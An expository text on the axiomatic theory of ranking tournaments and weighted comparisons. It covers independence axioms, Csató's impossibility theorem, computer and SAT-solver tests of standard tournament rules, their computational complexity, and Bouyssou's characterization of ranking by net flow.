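Independence of irrelevant matches and independence under cycle reversal each lead to the same ranking of a tournament when combined with neutrality and positive responsiveness, but they concern different changes. Reversing a cycle preserves all scores, though it may alter whom x and y beat. The matches irrelevant to ranking x against y are those that involve neither, so changing them may alter everyone else's scores but not the results of x and y.

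Van den Brink and Gilles compare the two ideas for weighted graphs, where the weight of an arc from x to y measures how strongly x dominates y. Two players may dominate each other to some extent. The cycle axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when the weights of all arcs in a cycle of two or three players change by the same amount. The other axiom requires the order of x and y to depend only on the arcs that start or end at one of them. They show with two ranking rules that neither axiom implies the other.

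**Ranking by outflow** orders the players by the total weight of their outgoing arcs. The order of x and y depends only on their outgoing arcs, but adding a cycle can change it. Suppose there are no arcs, so all players are tied. If we add a cycle of weight 1 through x, v and w, each of these has an outflow of 1, while y still has 0 and now ranks below x.

**The two-class ranking** puts the players with the highest net flow (outflow minus inflow) at the top and everyone else level below them. Adding a cycle raises each member's outflow and inflow equally, so it does not change the classes. But how two players rank against each other can depend on a match between other players. In a tournament, the top class consists of the Copeland winners, so the four-alternative example has a and b above c and d. If a beats d instead of losing to it, a is alone at the top and b is level with c, although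 neither b nor c played in that match.

The two-class ranking therefore separates the axioms for tournaments too. Ranking by outflow does not, because a player's outflow in a tournament is its score, but a rule that depends on the players' names can replace it. One such rule numbers a, b, c and d from 1 to 4 and ranks each player by the sum of the numbers of those it beats. The order of any two players depends only on their own results, yet reversing the cycle a, c, d changes c's total from 4 to 1 and d's from 1 to 3, so d overtakes c. This cannot happen under a neutral rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant matches, because the first half of Rubinstein's proof shows that such a rule ranks players with equal scores level.

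Van den Brink and Gilles consider ranking by outflow to be closer to Rubinstein's approach than ranking by net flow. Their earlier paper, *Ranking by Outdegree for Directed Graphs* (2003), extends Rubinstein's theorem to unweighted graphs in which a pair may have an arc in one direction, in both or in neither. For weighted graphs, they generalize his independence axiom to outflow monotonicity. This axiom requires that if player x ranks at least as high as player y, x must still do so after any change that does not decrease x's outflow along any arc or increase y's outflow along any arc.

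Together with neutrality and positive responsiveness, this axiom singles out ranking by outflow if all weights are 0 or 1, but not in general. The three axioms also allow ranking players by their outflow multiplied by the number of players they dominate. If all weights are 0 or 1, this product is the square of the number of outgoing arcs, so the ranking is the same, but with other weights it can differ. Van den Brink and Gilles therefore add a fourth axiom: if x ranks at least as high as y in each of two graphs, it must also do so in the sum of the graphs.

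### When players have met different opponents

In a tournament, every player meets every other exactly once, but real competitions are often less regular. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2018) mentions that Andre Agassi played Boris Becker 14 times and never played Björn Borg. In such cases, we can use matches between other players to judge how strong x's opponents were.

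Chebotarev and Shamis's self-consistency axiom takes this into account. Suppose we can pair each of x's matches with one of y's so that, in every pair, x did at least as well as y against an opponent who ranks at least as high. Then x must rank at least as high as y, and strictly above y if, in any pair, x's result is better or x's opponent ranks higher. The opponents' ranks come from this same ranking.

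Csató (2016) proves in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* that no ranking rule for competitions of this kind satisfies both self-consistency and independence of irrelevant matches. His example has four players in a circle, here called p, q, r and s, who each play only their two neighbors. Player s beats r, and every other match is a draw.

| Player | Draws | Other result |
|---|---|---|
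| p | q, s | – |
| q | p, r | – |
| r | q | loses to s |
| s | p | beats r |

Self-consistency determines the order of p and q in three steps:

1. Both p and r drew with q, but p drew with s while r lost to s. So p ranks above r.
2. Both s and q drew with p, but s beat r while q drew with r. So s ranks above q.
3. Suppose q ranked at least as high as p. Then s would rank above q, and p above r, so s would also rank above r. Compare p's opponents, q and s, with q's opponents, p and r: q ranks at least as high as p, and s ranks above r. Since p and q drew all their matches, p would have the same results against stronger opponents and would have to rank above q, a contradiction. So p ranks above q.

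If r beats s instead, the competition is the same as before with p and q swapped and r and s swapped, so the same argument puts q above p. But neither p nor q played in the match that changed, so independence of irrelevant matches requires their order to stay the same.

The match between r and s hardly seems irrelevant here, since it is the only match with a winner, and p drew with one of its players and q with the other. Counting points, with half a point for a draw, puts p and q level whoever wins that match. The least squares method, which corrects each player's result for the strength of the opposition, gives the order s, p, q, r if s wins and r, q, p, s if r wins. Csató finds self-consistency harder to dispute than independence of irrelevant matches. He also cites González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, who wrote in 2014 that when opponents differ, independence is "a property one would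 rather not have".

His theorem is an argument against ranking by points in Swiss-system chess events, where everyone plays the same number of rounds but not against the same opponents. It does not affect Rubinstein's theorem, because ranking by score satisfies both axioms in a round robin, where x and y have the same opponents except each other. If x's results are at least as good as y's, x has at least as many points, so x's opponents have at most as many points in total as y's. When the two sets of opponents are paired up, x's therefore can't be at least as strong in every pair and strictly stronger in one. So self-consistency requires x to rank strictly above y only when x has at least one better result, and then x also has more points.

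A weaker independence axiom is compatible with self-consistency even when opponents differ. Under least squares, if x and y have played every third player equally often, matches between other players do not affect the order of x and y. This condition always holds in a round robin, but it fails for p and q in Csató's example, because p has played s but not r, and q has played r but not s.

There is also an argument for keeping the full axiom, which Csató derives from neutrality and two other conditions. The first is that all players rank equally if all matches are draws. The second, strong order preservation, applies to a season split into two halves. If x ranks at least as high as y in both halves, x must rank at least as high as y over the whole season, and strictly higher if it ranked strictly higher in either half.

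To see why this is enough, suppose we reverse every result of a competition and add the reversed version to the original. All the results cancel, which leaves everyone level, so by strong order preservation the reversal must also reverse the order of any two players. Now suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, but changing a match between v and w puts y strictly above x. We add the changed competition to the reversal of the original. Player y is strictly above x in the changed competition and at least level with x in the reversal, so y must be strictly above x in the sum. But all the results in the sum cancel except those between v and w, which don't involve x or y, so x and y must be level, a contradiction.

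So a neutral rule that ranks all players equally when every match is a draw must violate strong order preservation if it depends on irrelevant matches. Csató proves that self-consistency is incompatible even with a milder form of order preservation, which applies only if all players have played the same number of matches in each half.

### How many results a ranking by score can contradict

Even in a round robin, ranking by score can disagree with most of the results. Nokhrin and Patrakeev (2025), in *Axiomatic and Erdős–Moon approaches to tournament rankings*, measure this disagreement by counting upsets. They don't count matches between players with equal scores as upsets.

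They start from a 1965 result of Erdős and Moon about orderings without ties. Given any ordering and its reverse, each match is an upset in exactly one of them, so one of the two has upsets in at most half of the matches. Erdős and Moon showed that one cannot guarantee a smaller share, because in some large tournaments every ordering has upsets in nearly half of the matches.

Nokhrin and Patrakeev allow ties but require rankings to satisfy given axioms. For each tournament, they take the permitted ranking with the fewest upsets. The Erdős–Moon number of the axioms is the smallest share of upsets that these rankings never exceed in any tournament. Without any axioms it would be 0, since a ranking that ties everyone has no upsets.

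The strict Copeland axiom requires a player with more wins to rank strictly higher. The full Copeland axiom also requires players with the same number of wins to tie, so only the ranking by number of wins satisfies it. Both axioms have an Erdős–Moon number of 3/4.

To see why it cannot be higher, take 2l players and split the ranking into a top half and a bottom half. Each half plays l(l − 1)/2 matches internally, and these add the same number of victories to both halves. Since the top half has at least as many victories in total, it must win at least half of the l² matches between the halves. At most l²/2 of those are therefore upsets. Even if every match within the halves is an upset too, the share of upsets is at most

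(l²/2 + l(l − 1)) / (l(2l − 1)) = (3l − 2)/(4l − 2),

which is less than 3/4. A similar calculation covers odd numbers of players.

To show that the share can come arbitrarily close to 3/4, Nokhrin and Patrakeev arrange 2l + 1 groups of 2l + 1 players in a circle and number the groups from 1. The players within each group also form a circle, and each beats the next l. Each player also beats the members of the next l groups, except that when two players have the same position in their groups, the one from the higher-numbered group wins.

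Without these exceptional matches, all players would have the same score, but because of them, each group's members have exactly one more victory than those of the group numbered just below. Ranking by score therefore puts the groups in descending numerical order. Yet a lower-numbered group wins nearly all its matches against the l groups just above it, and all these victories are upsets.

| Groups | Players | Matches | Upsets | Share |
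|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| 5 | 25 | 300 | 140 | 47% |
| 21 | 441 | 97,020 | 65,100 | 67% |
| 101 | 10,201 | 52,025,100 | 38,127,500 | 73% |

With 101 groups, reversing the ranking would reduce the upsets to about a quarter of the matches. But the scores range only from 5,050 to 5,150 out of 10,200 matches, so the ranking separates players who are almost equal. The example also needs a huge field, since even with 25 players, fewer than half of the results are upsets.

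A weaker axiom might allow rankings with fewer upsets. Nokhrin and Patrakeev consider one that applies only when x beats everyone that y beats and someone else as well, in which case x must rank above y. Ranking by score satisfies this axiom, so the axiom's Erdős–Moon number is at most 3/4, but they left the exact value open in November 2025.

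## Testing the standard rules

There are finitely many tournaments with a given number of alternatives, so a computer can check whether a rule satisfies an axiom on all of them. There are 64 tournaments with four alternatives, 1,024 with five and 32,768 with six. Each axiom relates the rule's choices from two tournaments, but the computer needs to make only a few comparisons per tournament.

To test a rule for neutrality, we need to try only swaps between alphabetical neighbors. These swaps can produce any renaming, and a rule that passes for two renamings also passes when we apply one after the other. With five alternatives, we therefore try four swaps instead of 119 renamings, but we must try them on every tournament. In the four-alternative example, a wins the knockout bracket with first-round matches a–b and c–d. If we swap a and b, b and c, or c and d, the bracket produces the winner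 that neutrality requires. But if we swap b and d, d wins, although a should. Swapping b and c, then c and d, then b and c again gives the same renaming, and the bracket fails at the third swap, which we apply to a tournament that differs from the original.

To test the two monotonicity axioms, we reverse each match whose loser the rule selects and check whether that alternative is still selected, or is the only one selected, depending on the axiom. With five alternatives there are 1,024 tournaments of 10 matches each, so this takes at most 10,240 comparisons.

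Ryser's theorem lets us test a rule for independence under cycle reversal without searching for cycles. We group the tournaments in which each named alternative has the same score, then check whether the rule chooses the same winners throughout each group. The four-alternative example belongs to a group of four tournaments. The uncovered set is {a, b, d} in two of them and {a, b, c} in the other two, so it violates independence.

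| Alternatives | Tournaments | Types, up to renaming | Groups with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 38 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 12 | 291 |
| 6 | 32,768 | 56 | 2,932 |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 456 | 36,961 |

If we know that a rule is neutral, we need to test monotonicity on only one tournament of each type. Seedig (2015) used this reduction in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* to compare rules on all tournaments with up to ten alternatives. The roughly 35 trillion tournaments with ten alternatives fall into about ten million types.

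One counterexample shows that a rule violates an axiom. If a complete search of the tournaments with a given number of alternatives finds none, the rule satisfies the axiom for that number but may violate it for a larger one. Slater's rule, for instance, is strongly monotonic with four alternatives but not with five.

### The results

Besides the rules from the first section, two others often appear in such comparisons. Laslier explained the **Markov rule** with a game of table tennis. The player at the table meets a random opponent, and the winner stays to play another random opponent. The rule selects the players who win the largest share of games in the long run. In the four-alternative example, the shares are 40% for a, 30% for b, 10% for c and 20% for d, so a wins. Brandt and colleagues point out that Google's PageRank algorithm for websites is closely related.

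The **tournament equilibrium set**, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990, is a recursive rule. The serious challengers of an alternative x are those the rule selects from the alternatives that beat x. A nonempty set is retentive if it contains all the serious challengers of each of its members. The rule selects the members of every retentive set that contains no smaller one. In the example, only d beats a and only a beats b. Both b and c beat d, but b beats c, so b is the only serious challenger of d. A retentive set that contains one of a, b and d must therefore contain all three, and one that contains c must also contain a, so the rule selects {a, b, d}.

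The next table gives the results for all these rules. A number in brackets is the smallest number of alternatives for which the rule fails.

| Rule | Neutrality | Monotonicity | Strong monotonicity | Independence under cycle reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes | No (4) | Yes |
| Uncovered set | Yes | Yes | No (4) | No (4) |
| Banks set | Yes | Yes | No (4) | No (4) |
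| Minimal covering set | Yes | Yes | No (4) | No (4) |
| Bipartisan set | Yes | Yes | No (4) | No (4) |
| Tournament equilibrium set | Yes | No (13 or more) | No (4) | No (4) |
| Slater | Yes | Yes | No (5) | No (4) |
| Markov | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (4) |
| Fixed knockout bracket | No (3) | Yes | Yes | No (4) |
| Choose everything | Yes | Yes | No (2) | Yes |

Neutrality and monotonicity hardly distinguish the standard rules, since only the bracket fails neutrality and only the tournament equilibrium set fails monotonicity. Independence under cycle reversal divides them much more sharply, because it requires the winners to depend only on the scores. Only Copeland's rule, the top cycle and the rule that chooses everything satisfy it, and of these only Copeland's is strongly monotonic.

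"Score" has to mean the number of victories here. Brandt and colleagues classify Copeland's rule, Slater's rule, the Markov rule and the bipartisan set as solutions based on scores, but the scores in the last three depend on who beat whom, so reversing a cycle can change them.

Other axioms would favor other rules. Stability, for example, requires a rule to select the same set from two collections of alternatives exactly when it selects that set from the two combined. Copeland's rule is not stable, since it selects {a, b} from the four-alternative example but only a when c and d are absent. The bipartisan set is stable, and Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that no stable rule is more selective.

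### Failures

With two alternatives, the rule that chooses everything already violates strong monotonicity, because the loser of the only match is chosen along with the winner, both before and after the result is reversed. With three alternatives, all the other neutral rules in the table agree with Copeland's rule, choosing the top alternative from a straight order and all three from a cycle. A bracket fails neutrality with three alternatives because it chooses only one member of the cycle.

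Most of the remaining failures follow from the four-alternative example. There, a neutral rule that is independent under cycle reversal selects either both or neither of a and b, and the same holds for c and d. Slater's rule and the Markov rule select a but not b. The uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set, the bipartisan set and the tournament equilibrium set select d but not c. All seven therefore fail independence under cycle reversal. The last five also violate strong monotonicity, since by the one-flip test a neutral and strongly monotonic rule cannot select d.

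The bracket is not neutral, so it needs a separate argument. In the example, a wins when the first-round matches are a–b and c–d. If we reverse the cycle formed by a, b and d, the winner changes to b, because b now beats a, c still beats d, and b beats c in the final. This failure requires at least four alternatives. With three, one of them enters in the final, and if the three form a cycle, it beats the winner of the first match whichever way the cycle runs.

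Slater's violation of strong monotonicity needs five alternatives. Number them 0 to 4, put them in a circle, and let each beat the next two. Rotating the circle changes nothing, so all five are Slater winners, including 0, which loses to 3 and 4. Now let 0 beat 3:

- The order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 contradicts two results, the victories of 4 over 0 and 1.
- The order 4, 0, 1, 2, 3 also contradicts two, the victories of 2 and 3 over 4.

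No order contradicts fewer than two results, because the cycles 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4 share no match and every order contradicts at least one result in each. So 0 and 4 are both Slater winners, although only 0 gained a win. The second order also places 0 above 3, so the new result fits both orders equally well.

### Why most of the rules are monotonic

In each proof below, x is a winner in a tournament T, y beats x in T, and T′ is the same tournament except that x beats y.

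An alternative belongs to the **top cycle** if chains of victories lead from it to every other alternative, and to the **uncovered set** if chains of at most two victories are enough. x never needs a chain that uses y's victory over x, because that step only leads back to x. The chains it needs therefore all still exist in T′.

If x is in the **Banks set** of T, it is at the top of a chain without cycles, and no alternative beats every member of the chain. Since x beats all the other members but loses to y in T, y isn't in the chain, and the chain is the same in T′. The only change is a new defeat for y, so still no alternative beats the whole chain. Any alternatives we can add to the chain therefore fit below x, and x stays in the Banks set.

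For the **minimal covering set**, suppose that x drops out, and let B be the minimal covering set of T′. Then B is also a covering set in T. The changed match involves x, so members of B cover every other outsider in T just as they do in T′. Some member of B beats x in T′, along with everything in B that x beats. That member also covers x in T, where x beats the same alternatives or one fewer. But every covering set of T contains the minimal one, so x was not in the minimal covering set of T, a contradiction.

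A similar argument works for the **bipartisan set**. Suppose that x has probability zero in the equilibrium of T′. No alternative has a positive average payoff against this mixture in T′. In T, the other alternatives do as well against it as in T′, because x has probability zero in the mixture, and x does no better than in T′. The mixture is therefore also an equilibrium of T. Since the equilibrium is unique, x had probability zero in T too, again a contradiction.

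For **Slater's rule**, Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, scores each alternative by the smallest number of results we must reverse to remove all cycles and put that alternative on top. Every order with x on top contradicts y's victory over x, so x's score is exactly one lower in T′. No other score can fall by more than one, because only one match has changed. So x remains a winner, but an alternative that was level with x may stay level, as 4 did in the circle.

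The **Markov rule** is strongly monotonic. In the circle, when the result is changed so that 0 beats 3, player 0 holds the table for 37.5% of the rounds and the runner-up, 4, for 25%. The general proof uses the average number of rounds that another player z holds the table between one round with x at the table and the next. This equals z's share divided by x's share. Changing a result so that x beats y can affect this ratio in two ways. When x holds the table and meets y, x now stays instead of giving way, and when y holds the table and meets x, x now takes over at once. Neither change gives z more rounds, so no player's share rises relative to x's. The ratio falls for y, and for every player who can get the table from y without x holding it in between, because x no longer loses the table to y.

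That leaves the players who cannot get the table from y in this way. Let R consist of y and the players who can. Since the table cannot pass from R to the remaining players, every member of R beats all of them. Suppose that in T, x loses to k members of R and beats l of them, where k is at least 1 because x loses to y. Let M be x's share, which is the largest, and let P be the combined share of the remaining players. In the long run, the table enters R as often as it leaves. Up to a common factor, it enters at the rate kM + (k + l)P and leaves at a rate of at most lM, because only x can take it away. Hence (k + l)P ≤ (l − k)M, so P is less than M. Each of the remaining players therefore had a smaller share than x in T and still does in T′, so x is the only winner.

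The neutral and strongly monotonic rules in earlier sections all chose among the Copeland winners, but the Markov rule, which is also neutral and strongly monotonic, does not always do so. Seedig found that with eight alternatives it can select a set that has no member in common with Copeland's. The characterization of Copeland's rule therefore needs independence under cycle reversal even to ensure that a rule chooses among the alternatives with the highest scores.

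### When small cases mislead

The uncovered set and the Banks set are equal in every tournament with up to six alternatives. Miller and others published a seven-alternative tournament in 1990 where they differ:

- a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.
- e beats f, f beats g, and g beats e.
- a, b and c all beat d, and d beats e, f and g.
- e beats a, f beats b, and g beats c, but a, b and c win their other matches against e, f and g.

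Alternative d is uncovered, since it reaches a through e, b through f, and c through g. But it is not in the Banks set. A chain with d at the top can contain at most two of e, f and g, because the three form a cycle. Alternative a beats d, f and g; b beats d, e and g; and c beats d, e and f, so at least one of them beats every member of any such chain.

Some differences between the rules appear only in much larger tournaments. In 1991, Laffond and Laslier constructed a tournament with 75 alternatives in which no Slater winner belongs to the Banks set. Others have since found an example with 14, and an exhaustive search has ruled out any with fewer than 11. Seedig also found that the Banks set and the bipartisan set share a member in every tournament with up to ten alternatives, but left open whether they always do.

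The tournament equilibrium set shows that a pattern confirmed in small tournaments can fail in larger ones. Schwartz conjectured that no tournament has two different minimal retentive sets. Later authors proved that the rule is monotonic if and only if the conjecture holds. A computer search confirmed it for up to 12 alternatives, and nobody found a counterexample for more than twenty years. In 2013, Brandt, Chudnovsky and others proved that one exists, with about 10<sup>136</sup> alternatives. Their proof was probabilistic and did not construct the tournament.

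In the same year, *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) gave a counterexample that fits on a page. It consists of two copies, X and Y, of a tournament with 12 alternatives, each divided into two halves of six. The first half of X beats the second half of Y, which beats the second half of X, which beats the first half of Y, which beats the first half of X. Every alternative in X therefore loses to six members of Y, but from all the alternatives that beat it, the rule selects only members of X. The first alternative in X, for example, loses to six others in X and six in Y, and the rule selects three of these twelve, all from X. So X is retentive, and by the same reasoning so is Y.

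The smallest counterexample to the conjecture therefore has between 13 and 24 alternatives, and the rule is monotonic when there are 12 or fewer. *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2016) proves the conjecture for several more classes of tournaments of any size. Brandt and colleagues say the rule arguably satisfies monotonicity "for all practical purposes", since counterexamples seem to be extremely rare. This is reasonable for a committee with five options, but it does not change the entry in the table.

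### Searching through rules with a SAT solver

One rule can be checked by going through tournaments, but there are far too many rules to check each one when looking for any that satisfies a list of axioms. With five alternatives, there are 12 types of tournament and 31 possible winning sets for each, which allows up to 31<sup>12</sup> neutral rules, or about 10<sup>18</sup>. With seven alternatives, the limit is about 10<sup>959</sup>. Symmetries make the true numbers smaller. With four alternatives, for example, they reduce the number of neutral rules from 15<sup>4</sup> = 50,625 to 2,025.

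Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, use a SAT solver for this search. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Their formula has one variable for each pair of a tournament T and a non-empty set X, and that variable is true if the rule selects X from T. The formula is a long list of clauses that must all hold.

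The first clauses require exactly one variable to be true for each tournament, so that the variables describe a choice rule. For neutrality, Brandt and Geist keep only one tournament of each type, because the choices from the others follow by renaming. If a symmetry of the tournament maps one alternative to another, they also exclude sets that contain only one of the two. They prove that these two steps together are equivalent to neutrality. With five alternatives, keeping one tournament per type reduces the number of variables from 1,024 × 31 = 31,744 to 12 × 31 = 372.

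Many other axioms forbid pairs of choices, and each forbidden pair becomes a clause requiring that the rule not select both X from T and Y from T′. For strong monotonicity, if x belongs to X and T′ is T with one of x's defeats turned into a victory, the clauses exclude every Y except {x}. For independence under cycle reversal, they exclude every Y except X whenever T and T′ have the same scores. If we add a clause requiring the rule to differ from Copeland's in at least one tournament, the formula has no solution, which is the characterization theorem for the chosen number of alternatives.

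Brandt and Geist studied strategic voting. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better set of winners by submitting a false ballot, which requires a way to compare sets. They use two, named after Jerry Kelly and Peter Fishburn. Under Kelly's comparison, a voter prefers one set to another only if each member of the first is at least as good as each member of the second. Fishburn's allows more comparisons. For example, a voter who ranks a above b above c prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c} under Fishburn's, because the second set only adds an alternative worse than both a and b. Kelly's does not rank these two sets, because b in the first is worse than a in the second. Fishburn's version of strategyproofness is harder to satisfy because more comparisons create more opportunities for manipulation.

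Including ballots would make the formula enormous, and Brandt and Geist show how to leave them out. A voter who submits a false ballot can overturn only results the voter agrees with, since the honest ballot already counts against the others. Strategyproofness can therefore be stated in terms of two tournaments and one voter's ranking. Unlike monotonicity, it cannot be tested one match at a time, because some rules cannot be manipulated by overturning one result but can be by overturning several. Single matches are still useful as a first test, because if no rule passes it, none is strategyproof. With six alternatives, this shortcut reduced the running time from almost five hours to three minutes.

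The first of the solver's two main results concerns the bipartisan set, which earlier work suggested might be the most selective tournament rule that is strategyproof in Kelly's sense. Within seconds, the solver found a more selective strategyproof rule for five alternatives. It differs from the bipartisan set in just one type of tournament, where a, b and c form a cycle and all beat d, d beats e, and e beats a, b and c. In that tournament, the bipartisan set contains all five alternatives, but the new rule leaves out e, the Copeland winner, which has three victories while no other alternative has more than two.

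The second result is that no neutral tournament rule for five or more alternatives is both Pareto-optimal and strategyproof in Fishburn's sense. A rule is Pareto-optimal if it never selects an alternative when all voters prefer some other one to it. With four or fewer alternatives, the uncovered set has both properties. The solver only had to handle the case of five. To extend the result to larger numbers, Brandt and Geist first prove that a tournament rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when all its winners are uncovered. Suppose a suitable rule existed for six alternatives. Given any tournament with five, we could add a sixth alternative that loses to all the others, apply the rule, and use its choice. The sixth alternative is covered and so never wins, and adding it does not affect which of the others are uncovered. This would give a suitable rule for five alternatives, which does not exist.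 The same argument extends the result from six to seven, and so on.

When a formula has no solution, a small part of it is often contradictory by itself. Brandt and Geist turned such a part into a proof that people can follow without a computer, so readers do not have to trust the program.

A computer search over small numbers of alternatives is only evidence about larger numbers unless a proof extends the result to them. Brandt and Geist observed that with five or more alternatives, the top cycle might be the most selective Condorcet-consistent tournament rule that is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense. A computer confirmed this for five, six and seven alternatives after 24 hours. In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, Brandt and Lederer (2021) then derived it for every larger number from a general theorem.

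### Rules that are hard to compute

To test a rule, we must be able to compute its winners. This is easy with six alternatives, where even Slater's rule involves only 720 orders. With 30 alternatives there are more than 10<sup>32</sup> orders, and Seedig had to leave Slater's rule out of some simulations because it was infeasible to compute.

| Rule | Deciding whether a given alternative wins |
|---|---|
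| Copeland, top cycle | Time proportional to the number of matches |
| Uncovered set, Markov | Polynomial time, by multiplying matrices |
| Bipartisan set, minimal covering set | Polynomial time, by linear programming |
| Banks set | NP-complete |
| Tournament equilibrium set | NP-hard |
| Slater | Complete for parallel access to NP |

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other question in NP can be translated into it. The sophisticated agenda algorithm from the section on neutrality quickly finds some member of the Banks set, but deciding whether a particular alternative d is a member may require searching a huge number of chains.

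Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2003 that this question is NP-complete. A later proof, presented by Brandt and colleagues, translates logical formulas of the kind that SAT solvers handle into tournaments. Each clause of the formula is true if at least one of its three statements holds, such as "p is true" or "q is false", and each statement becomes an alternative that d beats. For each clause there is also an outside alternative that beats d and can join the top of any chain that includes none of the clause's three alternatives. Further alternatives between the clauses prevent a chain from including both "p is true" and "p is false". So d is at the top of a maximal chain exactly when we can pick a statement from every clause without contradiction, which means that the formula has a solution.

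Slater's rule is probably harder still. A chain proves that an alternative is in the Banks set, but an ordering with x on top does not prove that x is a Slater winner, because some other ordering might contradict fewer results. We could settle whether x wins if we could get answers to a whole batch of NP questions at once. For every number k, we would ask whether some ordering contradicts at most k results and whether some ordering with x on top does. If the smallest k with a "yes" is the same in both cases, x wins. Brandt and colleagues still listed it as unknown whether this problem is as hard as every problem solvable with one such batch. Lampis proved that it is, by showing that every such problem can be translated into a question about a Slater winner.

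These rules remain hard to compute with few voters, even though a fixed number of voters cannot produce every tournament. Deciding membership is still NP-complete for the Banks set with five voters and NP-hard for the tournament equilibrium set with seven. For Slater's rule, an earlier proof of NP-hardness used 13 voters, and Lampis's stronger result needs only seven.

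## Ties and margins of victory

In the tournaments so far, every match has had a winner and every victory has counted the same. With an even number of voters, a match can also end in a tie, so Copeland's rule must specify how many points a tie is worth. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) gives one point for a victory, none for a defeat, and α points to each side for a tie, where α can be any fraction from 0 to 1. Llull's rule has α = 1.

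The value of α can decide an election. Suppose six voters have these ballots, best first:

- a, b, c, d
- a, c, d, b
- a, d, b, c
- b, c, d, a
- c, d, b, a
- d, b, c, a

Half the voters put a first and the other half put a last, so a ties with everyone. Among the other three candidates, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats b, each by four votes to two. Candidate a therefore has 3α points, and each of the others has 1 + α.

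| Points for a tie | Score of a | Score of b, c and d | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | b, c, d |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | a |

The value of a tie also affects what organizers can achieve with a preliminary round. Suppose only an outright winner of a preliminary group advances. Under Llull's rule, if organizers can make someone the sole winner by splitting the candidates into two groups whose winners meet in a runoff, they can also do it by sending only one group through a preliminary round. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves this and notes that it doesn't hold when ties are worth half a point.

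As Holliday notes, most definitions of Copeland's rule that allow ties score each alternative by its victories minus its defeats, which is equivalent to giving one point for a victory and half a point for a tie. With m alternatives, each plays m − 1 matches, so its victories minus its defeats equal 2s − (m − 1), where s is its score with half a point for each tie.

The axioms also favor counting a tie as half a point rather than 0 or 1. Once ties are possible, strong monotonicity should also cover a winner that turns a defeat into a tie, or a tie into a victory. If a tie is worth 0, a player in a three-way cycle who turns its defeat into a tie stays level with the player it beats. If a tie is worth 1 and three players have all tied, a player who turns its tie with one of the others into a victory stays level with the third. Any value strictly between 0 and 1 avoids both failures.

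Reversing a cycle does not further restrict α, the value of a tie, because each member still has one win and one loss in the cycle. But we can also cancel a three-way cycle by turning its results into ties. Each member then gets 2α points from these matches instead of 1, so the scores stay the same only if α = 1/2.

### Strengths, net flow and circuits

In 1992, Bouyssou extended the axioms to comparisons of any strength. He assigns each ordered pair of alternatives (x, y) a number R(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures the support for x over y. This could be the share of voters who prefer x, or the total weight of the criteria on which x does better. R(x, y) and R(y, x) need not add up to 1.

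The net flow of x is the total strength in its favor minus the total strength against it:

net flow of x = sum of R(x, y) − R(y, x) over all other alternatives y.

Ranking by net flow is already in practical use as part of PROMETHEE II, a method for decisions with several criteria.

Independence of circuits is the counterpart of independence under cycle reversal. A directed circuit leads from one alternative to the next and back to the start. The axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when we add the same positive or negative amount to every strength along a circuit of two or three alternatives, as long as all strengths stay between 0 and 1. This changes the total strength for each alternative on the circuit and the total against it by the same amount, so all net flows stay the same.

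A circuit of length two consists of R(x, y) and R(y, x). Since we can raise or lower both by the same amount, only their difference can matter. We can use circuits of length three to remove cycles. If R(x, y) = 0.9, R(y, z) = 0.6 and R(z, x) = 0.4, we can subtract 0.4 from each, which leaves 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

Reversing a three-cycle in a tournament takes two such changes. If x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, we subtract 1 along x, y, z and then add 1 along x, z, y. Between the two steps, all six strengths are 0.

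**Theorem (Bouyssou).** Ranking by net flow is the only ranking rule that is neutral, strictly monotonic and independent of circuits.

Bouyssou calls the second condition strong monotonicity. It requires that any improvement, however small, put an alternative strictly above those it was level with.

### From equal net flows to equal ranks

The proof first shows that if every alternative has the same net flow under two sets of strengths, changes along circuits can turn one set into the other. As in the proof of Ryser's theorem, we look at where the two sets differ. If one of an alternative's comparisons has to change, another must change to keep the alternative's net flow the same, and following these changes from one alternative to the next eventually closes a circuit. We change the strengths along this circuit by the smallest difference on it, which corrects at least one of them, and repeat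 until the two sets match.

Such a loop may run against the direction of some comparisons, and there we have to lower R(z, y) where a circuit would raise R(y, z). We can do this by raising R(y, z) and then subtracting the same amount from both R(y, z) and R(z, y). Longer circuits split into shorter ones along a chord, again as in Ryser's theorem.

The new difficulty is that strengths cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose we want to add 0.5 along the circuit a, b, c, d, and that R(b, d) = 0.2 and R(d, b) = 0.9. We could add 0.5 along a, b, d, then 0.5 along b, c, d, and finally subtract 0.5 from both comparisons between b and d. The first step raises R(b, d) to 0.7, but the second would raise R(d, b) to 1.4. So after the first step, we instead repeat a round of subtracting 0.1 from both comparisons between b and d and then adding 0.1 along b, c, d. After five rounds, each comparison along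 the four-circuit has risen by 0.5, and R(b, d) and R(d, b) are back at 0.2 and 0.9.

The rest of the proof is the same as for ranking tournaments by score. Alternatives with equal net flows must be ranked equally. If x has a higher net flow than y, we make their net flows equal and then undo the changes. With three or more alternatives, we can always change x's and y's comparisons with the others enough to do this.

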